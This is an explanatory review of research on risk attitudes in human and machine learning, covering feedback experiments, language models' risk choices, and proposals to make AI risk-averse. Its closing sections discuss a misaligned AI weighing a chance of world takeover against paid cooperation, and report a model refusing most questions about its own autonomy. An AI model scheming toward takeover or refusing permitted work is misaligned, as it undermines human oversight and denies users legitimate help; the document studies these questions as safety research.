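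Chi and colleagues show that the log only needs to cover what the best policy would do. Suppose a particular action in a particular situation would make up 20% of the best policy's behavior but makes up only 2% of the log. The ratio is 10, and the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the largest such ratio. Poor coverage of bad actions does little harm, because the learner should avoid them anyway.

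### Aversion to ignorance and aversion to spread

Pessimism resembles ordinary risk aversion, but it is an aversion to uncertainty about an action's mean. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (2012) separates *inherent* uncertainty, which remains even when the odds are known, from *parametric* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the odds and which learning can reduce.

The table compares the two attitudes, with 0.1 added to every payoff of the two gambles so that both are better than the sure 0 on average. The pessimistic value is the mean minus two standard errors, a simpler penalty than the one Chi and colleagues use. It assumes that the average in the log happens to be correct. The variance-averse value is the mean minus a fifth of the variance, which ranks options the same way as the formula in the first section with ρ = 5. It assumes that the learner knows the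 odds.

| Option | Times in the log | Pessimistic value | Variance-averse value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Symmetric gamble plus 0.1 | 10 | −0.53 | −0.10 |
| Symmetric gamble plus 0.1 | 1,000 | +0.04 | −0.10 |
| Skewed gamble plus 0.1 | 1,000 | −0.09 | −1.70 |
| Skewed gamble plus 0.1 | 10,000 | +0.04 | −1.70 |
| Sure 0.5 | 0 | Lowest possible | +0.50 |

The pessimistic learner accepts both gambles once it has enough data, while the variance-averse learner never does. The pessimistic learner refuses the sure 0.5, even though it has no spread, because nobody has tried it.

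Aversion to ignorance and aversion to spread overlap because the mean of a widely spread action is harder to estimate. The symmetric gamble plus 0.1 takes about 400 tries before its pessimistic value rises above 0, and the skewed one takes about 3,600. Until then, a learner averse only to ignorance looks averse to spread.

Another difficulty arises when the log comes from a learner that avoided actions after bad luck. The averages in that log may already be too low, and the pessimistic penalty lowers them further. Chi and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each log entry was drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

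Complete feedback in the log would solve the coverage problem but wouldn't make a pessimistic learner risk-neutral. Suppose the log records what both original gambles paid on each of 1,000 days. The penalty is about 0.06 for the symmetric gamble and 0.19 for the skewed one. Since the symmetric gamble's true mean is 0, its average exceeds the penalty in only about 2% of such logs, so the learner nearly always takes the sure 0. A longer log doesn't change this, because the penalty and the chance variation in the average shrink at the same rate, but the learner gives up less by being cautious. After 100,000 days, the penalty for the symmetric gamble is about 0.006, so the learner would rarely turn down a similar gamble whose mean was 0.02 above the sure option.

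## Experiments with partial and complete feedback in people and language models

Psychologists have a standard task for studying how people learn about risk from feedback. A participant chooses between two unlabelled buttons, often hundreds of times. Each button pays according to odds that the participant has to learn from the payoffs. After each choice, the screen shows either the chosen button's payoff (partial feedback) or both payoffs (complete feedback). Researchers have since given the same task to language models by describing the options and past payoffs in the prompt.

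### How strong the hot stove effect is in people

Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, tested 42 students in Japan on the task, with partial feedback and 400 rounds per problem. In two of the three problems, one button always gave 3 points, while the other was risky but averaged 3.2. Barron and Erev had earlier tested 48 people on each problem.

| Risky button, against a sure 3 | Risky choices, Barron and Erev | Risky choices, Fujikawa |
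|---|---|---|
| 4 with probability 0.8, otherwise 0 | 63% | 48% |
| 32 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 28% | 22% |

The results for the button that pays 32 are hard to interpret because people may have left it after early disappointments, as the hot stove effect predicts, or may have judged it by a few past payoffs, most of which were 0.

These explanations make opposite predictions for the button that pays 4. It beats the sure 3 in four rounds out of five, so someone who remembers only a few payoffs should prefer it, whereas the hot stove effect should make some people give it up after a 0. Barron and Erev's figure of 63% suggested that the hot stove effect is weak. Fujikawa argues from the lower figure of 48% that the hot stove effect matters as much as the neglect of rare outcomes and that the two roughly cancel out.

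The students varied widely. Eight of the 42 took the better button in fewer than 4% of rounds, while five took it in more than 90%. Three students took it exactly once in 400 rounds, as they might if a bad outcome had put them off. But a single try had an 80% chance of paying 4, so bad luck may not explain all three cases, and it can't explain the two students who never tried the button.

By contrast, the typical participant in Biele, Erev and Ert's study stayed risk-neutral when payoffs changed over time. This may be because a past loss is weaker evidence about an option whose payoffs change, so people have more reason to try it again.

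The two results may also be closer than they look. In Fujikawa's data, the median student took the risky button in 54% of rounds, and the average is lower because a minority almost abandoned it. The hot stove effect could therefore be strong in some people and absent in the typical one. (Fujikawa's risky button was slightly better on average, so 54% isn't a measure of risk neutrality.)

The gap between 63% and 48% comes from comparing different people in different laboratories, not from changing the feedback, so it is weak evidence about the effect's size. Fujikawa also draws an indirect comparison from earlier research. With complete feedback, people clearly neglected rare events. With partial feedback, they strongly neglected rare wins but didn't clearly neglect rare losses. We would expect this pattern if the hot stove effect operates only under partial feedback, where it would add to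 people's avoidance of gambles with a rare win and offset their attraction to gambles with a rare loss.

### Rare events when people see both payoffs

Psychologists call this neglect *underweighting of rare events*. People who learn from experience choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are, while people who read a description of the odds tend to do the opposite.

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) tested people and language models on gambles that almost match the skewed gamble and its mirror image. Each of the 110 people made 100 choices in one of four tasks, with complete feedback.

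In one task, people chose between a sure 0 and a gamble that paid +10 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. The gamble was worth +0.1 on average, but people took it only 28% of the time. In another, the gamble paid −10 with probability 0.1 and +1 otherwise. It was worth −0.1 on average, but people took it 71% of the time. In both tasks, people mostly chose the option that was worse on average, even though they saw both payoffs in every round.

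A learner that recalled three random past rounds before each choice would take these gambles 27% and 73% of the time, close to the human rates. But people's choices followed patterns that random recall doesn't produce. A rare event had the least influence on their choices three rounds after it happened, and its influence then grew again. Surprises also made people switch, sometimes in the wrong direction. People who had avoided the gamble switched to it 58% of the time just after it lost 10, but only 48% of the time just after it paid 1. Horowitz and Plonsky think that people look for patterns in the sequence of payoffs, which would explain both the delayed reaction and the neglect of rare events.

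People may also become less sensitive to the payoffs of unchosen options over repeated choices. Otto and Love (2010), in *You don't want to know what you're missing*, cite Yechiam and Busemeyer, among others, for this finding. If it holds, a long experiment with complete feedback may correct the neglect of rare events less than we would expect from the number of outcomes people see.

### Risk taking that rises before the first outcome

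All the explanations so far assume that feedback changes choices through what people learn from it. Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in seven experiments with 540 participants, reported in *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences*.

Their participants read the odds instead of learning them. In the main experiments, a risky option paid 40 or 60 points with probability 10%, 50% or 90%, and otherwise nothing. The alternative was usually a sure amount. Participants faced the same choice ten times in a row and got feedback in only some blocks.

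Both partial and complete feedback increased risk taking. The increase was about the same whether the gamble was the better or the worse option, so feedback didn't help people earn more. The share of choices that maximised expected payoff stayed the same with partial feedback and fell by about two percentage points with complete feedback.

The timing of the increase is the main evidence that learning alone does not explain it. When participants didn't know in advance whether a block included feedback, risk taking rose only from the second or third round. When the researchers announced the feedback at the start of the block, risk taking rose in the first round, before participants had seen any outcome in that block. This first-round difference was not statistically significant in one of the four experiments that tested it, but it was clear across all four. The announcement contained no information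 about the gamble, so Nasioulas and colleagues conclude that people were reacting to the prospect of seeing the outcomes.

They propose a different motive for each kind of feedback. With partial feedback, people may gamble out of curiosity, because taking the gamble is the only way to learn how it turns out. Unlike the exploration bonus in upper confidence bound algorithms, this curiosity couldn't improve later choices, because the participants already knew the odds.

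Nasioulas and colleagues suggest that anticipated regret explains the effect of complete feedback, since people who take the sure amount may learn that the gamble would have won. In support of this, the effect of complete feedback grew with the gamble's chance of winning, while the effect of partial feedback was about the same at all three probabilities. Curiosity can't explain the effect of complete feedback, because people see the gamble's outcome whichever option they choose.

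The regret explanation needs an adjustment to account for gambles that rarely win. A gamble that wins 10% of the time does worse than the sure amount in nine rounds out of ten, so people who want to avoid regret should take it less often when they expect complete feedback. In the experiments, however, feedback made almost no difference to how often people took these gambles. Nasioulas and colleagues therefore add the assumption that regret also depends on the size of the payoffs.

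Nasioulas and colleagues also found that participants were less likely to repeat a gamble after a win than after a loss, especially when wins were rare. The hot stove effect would produce the reverse. They attribute this to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a win makes another win less likely, and take it as evidence against any remaining role for learning. But their participants had read the odds, so a loss gave them no reason to think worse of the gamble, as it would if they were choosing between unlabelled buttons. The experiments show that feedback can change risk taking without learning, but they don't measure the hot stove effect in tasks where people have to discover the odds.

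The finding complicates comparisons between partial and complete feedback. Switching from partial to complete feedback changes both which outcomes people see and what they expect to feel or find out. If risk taking then rises, the removal of sampling bias is only one possible cause.

### Discounting good news about the other option

Complete feedback also helps only if people learn from it evenly. In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) compared 20 people who saw only the payoff of the option they chose with 20 who saw the payoffs of both options. The researchers fitted each person's choices with a model that has separate learning rates for good and bad surprises.

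With partial feedback, people learned more from outcomes that were better than expected than from those that were worse. With complete feedback, they did the same for the option they chose, but for the option they rejected, they learned more from outcomes that were worse than expected. They therefore gave more weight to outcomes that confirmed their choice. A simple model with one learning rate for confirming outcomes and a lower one for disconfirming outcomes fitted their choices best.

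A habit of repeating the previous choice could look much like this pattern, because someone with that habit also seems to ignore bad news. Palminteri and colleagues also tested a model that included this habit, and it fitted less well.

The symmetric gamble shows the likely effect on risk attitudes. Suppose a learner uses a learning rate of 0.3 for outcomes that confirm its choice and 0.1 for outcomes that disconfirm it. While it keeps gambling, wins count three times as much as losses, and its estimate of the gamble's value settles around +0.5. While it keeps taking the sure 0, losses count three times as much as wins, and the estimate settles around −0.5. Complete feedback therefore strengthens whichever choice the learner is already making. Because the two cases are symmetric, about half of such learners should end up favouring the gamble, which makes them risk-neutral as a group even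 though each has a strong preference and a wrong estimate.

In one experimental condition, both options had a 50% chance of a reward, so neither was better. People with a larger learning bias developed a stronger preference for one of them.

With partial feedback, only the chosen option's value changes, so the bias raises the gamble's value whenever the learner chooses it. This works against the hot stove effect. It may be one reason people often seem less cautious than simulated learners that use equal learning rates, though these experiments don't test that.

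### Values that depend on the alternative

People also tend to learn how good an option is relative to its alternative, rather than how much it pays. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, in which 60 people learned about fixed pairs of symbols. The symbols in one pair could each win 1 euro, and those in another could each win 10 cents. The better symbol in a pair won 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. Other pairs worked the same way with losses.

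The researchers then mixed the pairs and asked people to choose without feedback. People chose the better 10-cent symbol, worth 7.5 cents on average, in 71% of its comparisons, but chose the worse 1-euro symbol, worth 25 cents on average, in only 41%. They also preferred the 10-cent symbol when the two appeared side by side, because it had been the better option in its own pair and they had partly lost track of the difference in scale.

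A model that mixed absolute and relative values explained the choices better than models that used only one kind. A purely relative learner would treat a win of 10 cents like a win of 1 euro, much as GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt to a similar size. Bavard and colleagues report that people relied more on relative values when they had more information about outcomes, so complete feedback can increase this distortion.

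In *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning*, however, Barakchian, Vahabie and Nili Ahmadabadi (2022) found relative valuation with both partial and complete feedback. Their participants learned about two options that each paid 64 points on average, one shown beside an option worth 54 and the other beside an option worth 44. When participants later chose between the two, about 65% preferred the one that had appeared with the 44-point option, whichever feedback they had received. The evidence is modest, because the preference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted all four presentations of the choice instead of just the first.

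Complete feedback improved ordinary learning, with participants choosing the better option 88% of the time during training, compared with 76% under partial feedback. At the end, they estimated the payoffs of the better options fairly accurately but underestimated those of the worse ones. Sampling bias could explain the underestimates under partial feedback, but those under complete feedback would need another cause, such as relative valuation or the discounting of good news about unchosen options.

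Relative valuation can also look like a risk attitude. Someone who learned about the symmetric gamble alongside a sure −0.5 would tend to overvalue it and might later choose it over a sure 0, while someone who learned about it alongside a sure +0.5 might choose the sure 0.

### When the unchosen payoff is accurate but misleading

In all these tasks, the unchosen payoff was relevant to the decision. Otto and Love designed a task in which seeing the unchosen payoff draws people towards the worse option. They asked 78 students to make 250 choices between two buttons. In any round, the short-term button paid 20 points more than the long-term one, but each long-term choice raised the payoffs of both buttons by 7 points for the next ten rounds.

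A long-term choice therefore lost a student 20 points at once and gained 70 later. A student who always pressed the long-term button would soon earn about 80 points per round, compared with 30 for one who always pressed the short-term button. Students had to discover this for themselves.

| Payoffs shown | Long-term choices | Share of possible points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen button only | 49% | 67% |
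| Both buttons, accurate | 21% | 51% |
| Both buttons, with false figures for the unchosen one | 90% | 93% |

Students did worse when they were shown accurately what the other button would have paid. After each long-term choice, they saw that the other button would have paid more, and 19% of them never made a second long-term choice. Otto and Love compare this to the hot stove effect, although here students abandoned an action because the alternative would have paid more.

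The false figures made the long-term button look slightly better in every round. Students who saw them did very well, so the extra numbers themselves weren't confusing. Accurate payoffs for a single round caused trouble because they left out the consequences for later rounds.

The task shows a limit of complete feedback in problems with several steps. To know what an unchosen action was worth, a learner would also need to know what would have followed from it, and the payoff for a single round doesn't include that. The task doesn't measure a risk attitude, because it involves almost no chance.

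### Language models that react to the last round

Horowitz and Plonsky gave their four tasks to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, again with complete feedback. They presented the history either as a running conversation or as a list of all past rounds repeated in every prompt. Forty copies of each model played each task in each format.

| Task | People | Gemini, list | Gemini, conversation | GPT, list | GPT, conversation |
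|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the gamble with a rare win of 10 (better than the sure 0) | 28% | 16% | 14% | 33% | 49% |
| Took the gamble with a rare loss of 10 (worse than the sure 0) | 71% | 74% | 85% | 90% | 82% |
| Chose 8 or 0 over 6 or 0, where both win together | 91% | 96% | 67% | 77% | 59% |
| Chose 9 or 0 over 6 or 0, where one wins when the other loses | 65% | 61% | 50% | 53% | 51% |

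The models resembled people in these averages. They mostly neglected rare events, and they did better when the options won and lost together, because the better option then never paid less than the other. When one option won only if the other lost, the better option paid more in only half the rounds, and most of the models split their choices about evenly.

The models did not resemble people in the order of their choices. They mostly took whichever option had paid more in the previous round. This rule matched 78–91% of their choices on average, compared with 67% for people. In the task where one option won when the other lost, both models followed the rule in almost every choice when the history was presented as a conversation. After a loss of 10, the models avoided the gamble for one round and then went back to it. Unlike people, they showed no delayed reaction to rare events and no switching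 after surprises.

A learner that considers only the last round chooses the gamble with the rare loss in 90% of rounds, however large the loss is, even with complete feedback.

GPT-4o mini chose the gamble with the rare win 49% of the time, seemingly because it followed a different simple rule rather than because it was risk neutral. The rule is to stay with an option after a positive payoff and switch otherwise, and it matched the model's choice in 92% of rounds. In this task, the sure option pays 0 and the gamble usually pays −1, so a model following the rule would switch in most rounds and take the gamble about 53% of the time, however large the rare win was.

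The models could have done better by averaging the payoffs, at least when the prompt listed every past round. But Horowitz and Plonsky required a one-character answer, so the models could not write out a calculation. They suggest that training to predict the next word may lead models to give more weight to recent text. A model that reasons at length before choosing might behave differently.

### Optimism about chosen options in a language model

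*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Claude v1.3 shows the human pattern of learning rates. The model played pairs of imaginary slot machines, and the prompt listed its past results.

With partial feedback, Claude's fitted learning rate was 0.87 for outcomes better than expected and 0.10 for worse ones, a larger gap than in people. If Claude learned at exactly these rates, it would estimate that a machine that wins a quarter of the time wins about three-quarters of the time, and that one that wins three-quarters of the time is nearly certain to win. It would still rank the better machine higher, and its choices did improve with experience.

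A second task compared the two kinds of feedback. Claude again learned more from good surprises than from bad ones about the machine it had chosen, but it learned more from bad surprises about the machine it had not chosen. Palminteri and colleagues found the same confirmation pattern in people. Claude still chose better with complete feedback. By the end, it fell short of the best choice by an average of 0.02 points per round, compared with 0.07 with partial feedback.

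The wording of the prompt also affected learning. In another task, the prompt attributed some of the past plays to "someone else". Claude gave good and bad surprises equal weight when learning from those plays, but still gave good surprises more weight when learning from its own. Describing an agent's history as someone else's might therefore help it learn more evenly from the same kind of information, although Schubert and colleagues tested this only with slot machines.

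In a more recent experiment, *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), copies of Llama-3.3-70B chose among nine locations. Higher-numbered locations offered more reward and a greater risk of attack by a predator. The models knew the rewards but had to learn the risk from experience, so the feedback appears to have been partial. In the later individual rounds, 100 copies given no instructions about personality chose an average location of 4.3, compared with 4.9 for 764 people. Predators caught the copies in 24% of rounds, compared with 33% for people.

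This caution may not be a hot stove effect. The models earned slightly more per round than people did, and the experiment had no condition with complete feedback. Changing the prompt also moved the average location by much more than the difference between models and people. The average was 3.1 when Okada and colleagues gave the model a risk-averse persona and 7.2 when they gave it a risk-seeking one.

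This experiment dates from 2026 but used a model released in 2024, and the other models are no newer. Their learning patterns may not carry over to current models.

### Learning in the prompt and learning in the weights

The language models in these experiments learned only from the record of past choices and payoffs in their prompts, which is called *in-context learning*, and their weights did not change. The sampling bias and normalised advantages in the earlier sections affect a model's weights during training, so these experiments neither confirm nor refute those effects. A model could acquire a dislike of gambles through training and still react mainly to the last round when it reads a list of payoffs.

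In a further experiment connecting the two kinds of learning, Schubert and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on two-option tasks. They then froze the weights and tested how the networks learned from new results. Like Claude, the networks learned more from better-than-expected results for options they chose, more from worse-than-expected results for options they did not choose, and equally from both when the choice was not free. This pattern emerged from training that rewarded only total payoff.

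These networks outperformed both Claude and people, which suggests that the pattern can be part of a good strategy. This may be because a learner with a long record of wins from one machine is right to give little weight to a single loss, and a model with constant learning rates can represent this only as a low rate for bad news. The rates are fitted to choices, so they don't establish that the learner overestimates the payoff. Asking a language model to state its payoff estimates would test their accuracy more directly.

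In-context learning can still matter for a system whose weights never change. An agent that keeps a log of its attempts usually gets partial feedback, and it might stop using a tool after one early failure. These experiments don't settle whether that happens, because Horowitz and Plonsky gave their models only complete feedback, Schubert and colleagues offered no sure option, and Okada and colleagues did not vary the feedback. A direct test would have a model choose repeatedly between the symmetric gamble and a sure 0, and would show the gamble's payoff after sure choices in only half of the runs.

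## Risk attitudes of language models after post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict text (*pre-training*), then adjust its weights using example answers, preference comparisons and rewards (*post-training*). To measure the model's risk attitude after post-training, researchers usually describe a gamble, including its odds, and ask the model to choose. In such a test the model has no past payoffs to learn from, so its choices depend on its training and the wording of the prompt.

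### Base models and tuned models

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared six open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On a 13-question test from financial planning, all six scored between 22.7 and 27.8 points, which classed them as average risk takers. The instruction-tuned models' scores changed more when the models were prompted to make aggressive or cautious choices. Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 21 to 31 points, and its instruction-tuned version from 15 to 42.

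Wang and colleagues then recorded the models' choices between pairs of lotteries and fitted many kinds of utility function to them. The table shows how often the best-fitting function predicted a model's choices on new pairs, where random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Type | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pre-trained | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 94% |
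| Qwen2.5-7B | Pre-trained | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | Mathematics | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 60% |

If no utility function predicts a model's choices well, a single measure of its risk aversion means little. Instruction tuning seems to make choices more orderly, but not necessarily more cautious, since many of the best-fitting utility functions were not concave. Wang and colleagues also conclude that utility functions fit preference-trained models poorly. This conclusion is harder to assess because they don't identify in their results which models they count as preference-trained, and developers often use preference comparisons in instruction-tuned models too.

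There is more direct evidence that tuning causes caution. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increased risk aversion. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2–8%, and prompting did not remove the added caution. An earlier version (2024) compared a tuned model with its base model and found that the tuned one invested more cautiously, especially in a recession. Both models had the same pre-training, so the tuning must account for the difference. But the tuned model may have learned caution by imitating cautious answers in the tuning examples, rather than from feedback about outcomes.

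### Stakes, wording and beneficiaries

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) estimated more recent models' *certainty equivalents* for gambles. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the model considers equally good. In one test, each gamble had an equal chance of paying 50% or 150% of its average value, and the averages ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows how much of the average each model would give up for certainty.

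| Model | Given up at $10 | Given up at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% |
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | Near 0% | Near 0% |

At the highest stakes, Sonnet 5 would accept about $7.6 million in place of a gamble worth $10 million on average, giving up about 24%. A decision-maker with logarithmic utility would give up 13% at every scale, whereas the four frontier models give up a larger percentage at high stakes than at low ones. Someone who tested one of them only with small investments would therefore underestimate its caution with large ones.

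Mikaelson and colleagues don't determine why the frontier models become more cautious as stakes rise. The models may be reproducing human behaviour, since people tend to do the same, or post-training may have taught them to be careful when more is at stake. The two models that stayed close to risk-neutral are smaller and come from other developers, so comparing them with the frontier models can't show which explanation is correct.

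Wording mattered less than stakes for most of the frontier models. In a test with a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing, dozens of rewordings barely changed the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opus 5's shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. Opus 5 was the less stable model according to Mikaelson and colleagues' figures, although they describe it as the more stable one. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly risk-neutral in this test but became risk-averse when the payoffs were large sums of money, so a model that answers one question consistently may still show a different risk attitude on another.

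OpenAI's full-size models have become more risk-neutral over time. The certainty equivalent for the same gamble rose from 7.6 tokens with GPT-4.1 to 9.3 with GPT-5.1 and 9.5 with GPT-5.6. The last figure counts as neutral because the sure amounts were whole numbers, and a neutral model switches between 9 and 10. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models increasingly calculate the expected value and act on it. Older models usually calculated it correctly too, but let details of the scenario override it. Among answers that followed the expected value, the share that ignored the scenario altogether rose from 35% with GPT-4o to 93% with GPT-5.6. This evidence comes from the models' written explanations, which may not describe how they reached their choices.

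Several models were more cautious when choosing for someone else. Kimi K3 valued a gamble with an average payout of 10 tokens at 9.6 when choosing for itself and 7.8 when choosing for a person. The figures for Opus 5 were 9.1 and 8.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol valued the gamble the same in both cases.

Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. In a choice about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Counting these refusals as safe choices would have made the model's risk attitude seem to depend on the order of the options.

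This benchmark used only gambles with even odds, so a model could look risk-neutral on it even if its training signal kept only the order of outcomes. Losing the sizes of the outcomes affects choices about the skewed gamble and its mirror image, but not about the symmetric one.

Other studies vary how a model encounters risk. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik gave 20 models either described odds or past experience, and contrasted the choices of reasoning models with those of conversational ones. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong and colleagues (2026) aim to provide a basis for auditing risky decisions in interactive settings.

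### Why these measurements seldom identify the cause

Released models usually differ in their pre-training text, preference data and reward training all at once. If a model refuses a large symmetric gamble, the refusal may come from cautious financial advice in its pre-training text, from judges who preferred careful answers, or from a reward-training update rule that penalises spread, and it looks the same in each case.

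Ouyang and colleagues found that tuning for good conduct makes models more risk-averse, while Mikaelson and colleagues found that most newer models are closer to risk-neutral. These findings may be compatible, because tuning could make any given model more cautious even if newer generations, which differ in many other ways, are less cautious overall. For example, more training on mathematics might encourage newer models to rely on expected values, though neither study tests this.

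Described gambles are also a poor test for the hot stove effect. If a model stopped recommending a kind of action after bad results early in training, its reluctance might apply only to that kind of action. It could still answer a question about an abstract lottery by calculating its average payoff.

To identify a cause, researchers would have to train copies of the same base model and change one part of the training at a time. For example, one copy could learn from judges who see how a recommendation turned out and another from judges who don't. Bereket and Leskovec ran a similar comparison for forecasts, removing only the division by the standard deviation.

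### Fitting a model to a chosen utility function

Developers can also train a model to have a risk attitude they choose. Wang and colleagues took six target utility functions, some risk-averse and one risk-seeking, and used each to label choices between described lotteries. Showing a model up to 40 labelled examples in the prompt didn't help it follow the target function, but fine-tuning did. They tested supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the labelled choice, and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the labelled choice more probable relative to the alternative without a separate reward model.

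DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target. After DPO, the models agreed with the labels on 85–98% of new pairs. The labels contained some deliberate randomness, so even the target functions predicted only 94% to nearly 100% of them.

On a questionnaire about five areas of life, models trained towards different risk attitudes differed most in financial risk taking and much less in the ethical, health, recreational and social areas. A developer who trains a model on lotteries therefore can't assume that it will take the same attitude to medical risks.

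### The case for constant absolute risk aversion

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that developers should make AI systems risk-averse about the resources they control, such as money and computing power. The aim is to protect against *misaligned* systems, which have goals their developers did not intend. If a risk-neutral system thought it had a 50% chance of taking over the world, it would cooperate only in return for more than half the world's resources, but a risk-averse system might accept a small payment.

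They recommend *constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA), with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where w is the system's wealth and α sets the strength of its caution. Their main example uses α = 0.01 per dollar. Utility never reaches 1, however large w becomes, so a 50% chance of taking over and otherwise having nothing is worth at most 0.5. Suppose the system thinks there is a 51% chance that people will honour an offer of x dollars. Cooperation is then worth

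0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)),

which exceeds 0.5 once x is above 100 ln 51, or about 393. Thornley and MacAskill therefore give the necessary offer as about $394. If the system discounts future payments at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth that much.

The certainty equivalent of a gamble X under this utility function is

−(1/α) ln E[exp(−αX)].

Jiang and colleagues used this formula, with β = −α, to encourage risk taking. The table applies it to the three gambles at α = 0.01, first with payoffs in dollars and then with payoffs a hundred times larger.

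| Gamble, against a sure 0 | Certainty equivalent, payoffs in dollars | Certainty equivalent, payoffs in hundreds of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | −$0.005 | −$43 |
| Skewed (rare large win) | −$0.04 | −$89 |
| Mirror image (rare large loss) | −$0.05 | −$670 |

The system is almost risk-neutral about a dollar and extremely cautious about a few hundred dollars. On the gambles in Mikaelson and colleagues' benchmark, it would give up about 1% of the average payoff at $10, 43% at $1,000 and almost 50%, the maximum possible, at $10 million. It would therefore be less cautious than Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash at $10, but far more cautious than any model in the table at $10 million.

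CARA also makes the correct choice easy to determine. Adding the same amount to every outcome multiplies each term exp(−αX) by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking of options. A trainer therefore doesn't need to know what starting wealth the system assumes. Risk neutrality is the only other attitude in expected-utility theory with this property.

Too much caution causes a different problem. Suppose a system can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. It cooperates at α = 0.01, but above about 0.07 it steals because the theft is more likely to succeed. Developers can also aim for a much lower α. At α = 0.000001, the offer needed in the takeover example rises to about $3.94 million, which Thornley and MacAskill think developers could still afford to pay a very capable system.

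### From small prizes to astronomical ones

Developers can train a model on small gambles, but the proposal protects them only if the model is also cautious about enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RiskAverseOOD to test this. They trained Qwen3-8B to make CARA choices with prizes of at most $100, then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. In each test question, a safer option represented cooperating with people and a riskier one represented rebelling.

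| Method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers | About 70% |
| Tie training | About 70% |
| DPO | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

Tie training is supervised fine-tuning in which some questions have two or more equally good answers. Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it answers, without changing its weights. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models.

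These are large improvements, but Zhang and colleagues don't consider them reliable enough for a safeguard. If a model cooperated in 70% of situations and its choices were independent, it would cooperate in ten situations in a row only about 3% of the time. A reward model did much better, ranking risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or overcautious reasoning in 99.6% of pairs, but recognising the better of two answers is easier than producing it.

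A model can also score high at astronomical stakes by ignoring the size of prizes and picking the option with the best chance of one. A CARA agent makes the same choice when every prize is far above a few hundred dollars, because u is then close to 1 for all of them. The theft example distinguishes the two, because a model that considers only the chance of winning would steal the $10.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of overcaution. They trained four newer models using a *constitution*, a short first-person description of a risk-averse character that also states the CARA function. A frozen copy of each model was given the constitution and acted as the teacher. The student answered open-ended questions about risky decisions without the constitution, and training moved its word probabilities towards the teacher's. None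 of the training questions offered a choice between two options with numerical odds.

The method was competitive with Zhang and colleagues' training methods on their own benchmark. Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format, for example by embedding the decision in a longer task or replacing numerical odds with words. The best students from the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time in these tests, compared with 46–57% for models trained on the benchmark's format. When there was no menu of options, models trained on menus often answered in their usual template and put the whole budget on the gamble.

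The Qwen figures are for the best of twelve constitutions, so they probably overstate what a developer would get from a constitution chosen in advance. For the two Gemma models, training on the benchmark's format worked as well or better. The larger Gemma student was too cautious on every question near the CARA indifference point, so it had learned to avoid risk but not how much risk to accept.

Describing the model's character worked better than giving it procedures to follow, and adding worked examples often made the results worse. The amount of training mattered more than either choice. The Gemma models changed little during the first few million tokens and then improved sharply.

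### Objections and replies

Thornley and MacAskill raise many of the objections themselves. Perhaps the most serious is that nobody can safely train a system on a genuine opportunity to take over, so success depends on extrapolation. They reply that other alignment methods face the same difficulty, and that even a loose preference for modest, likely payments would offer some protection. The results from RiskAverseOOD partly support this, although choosing an option in a hypothetical question is very different from giving up a real opportunity.

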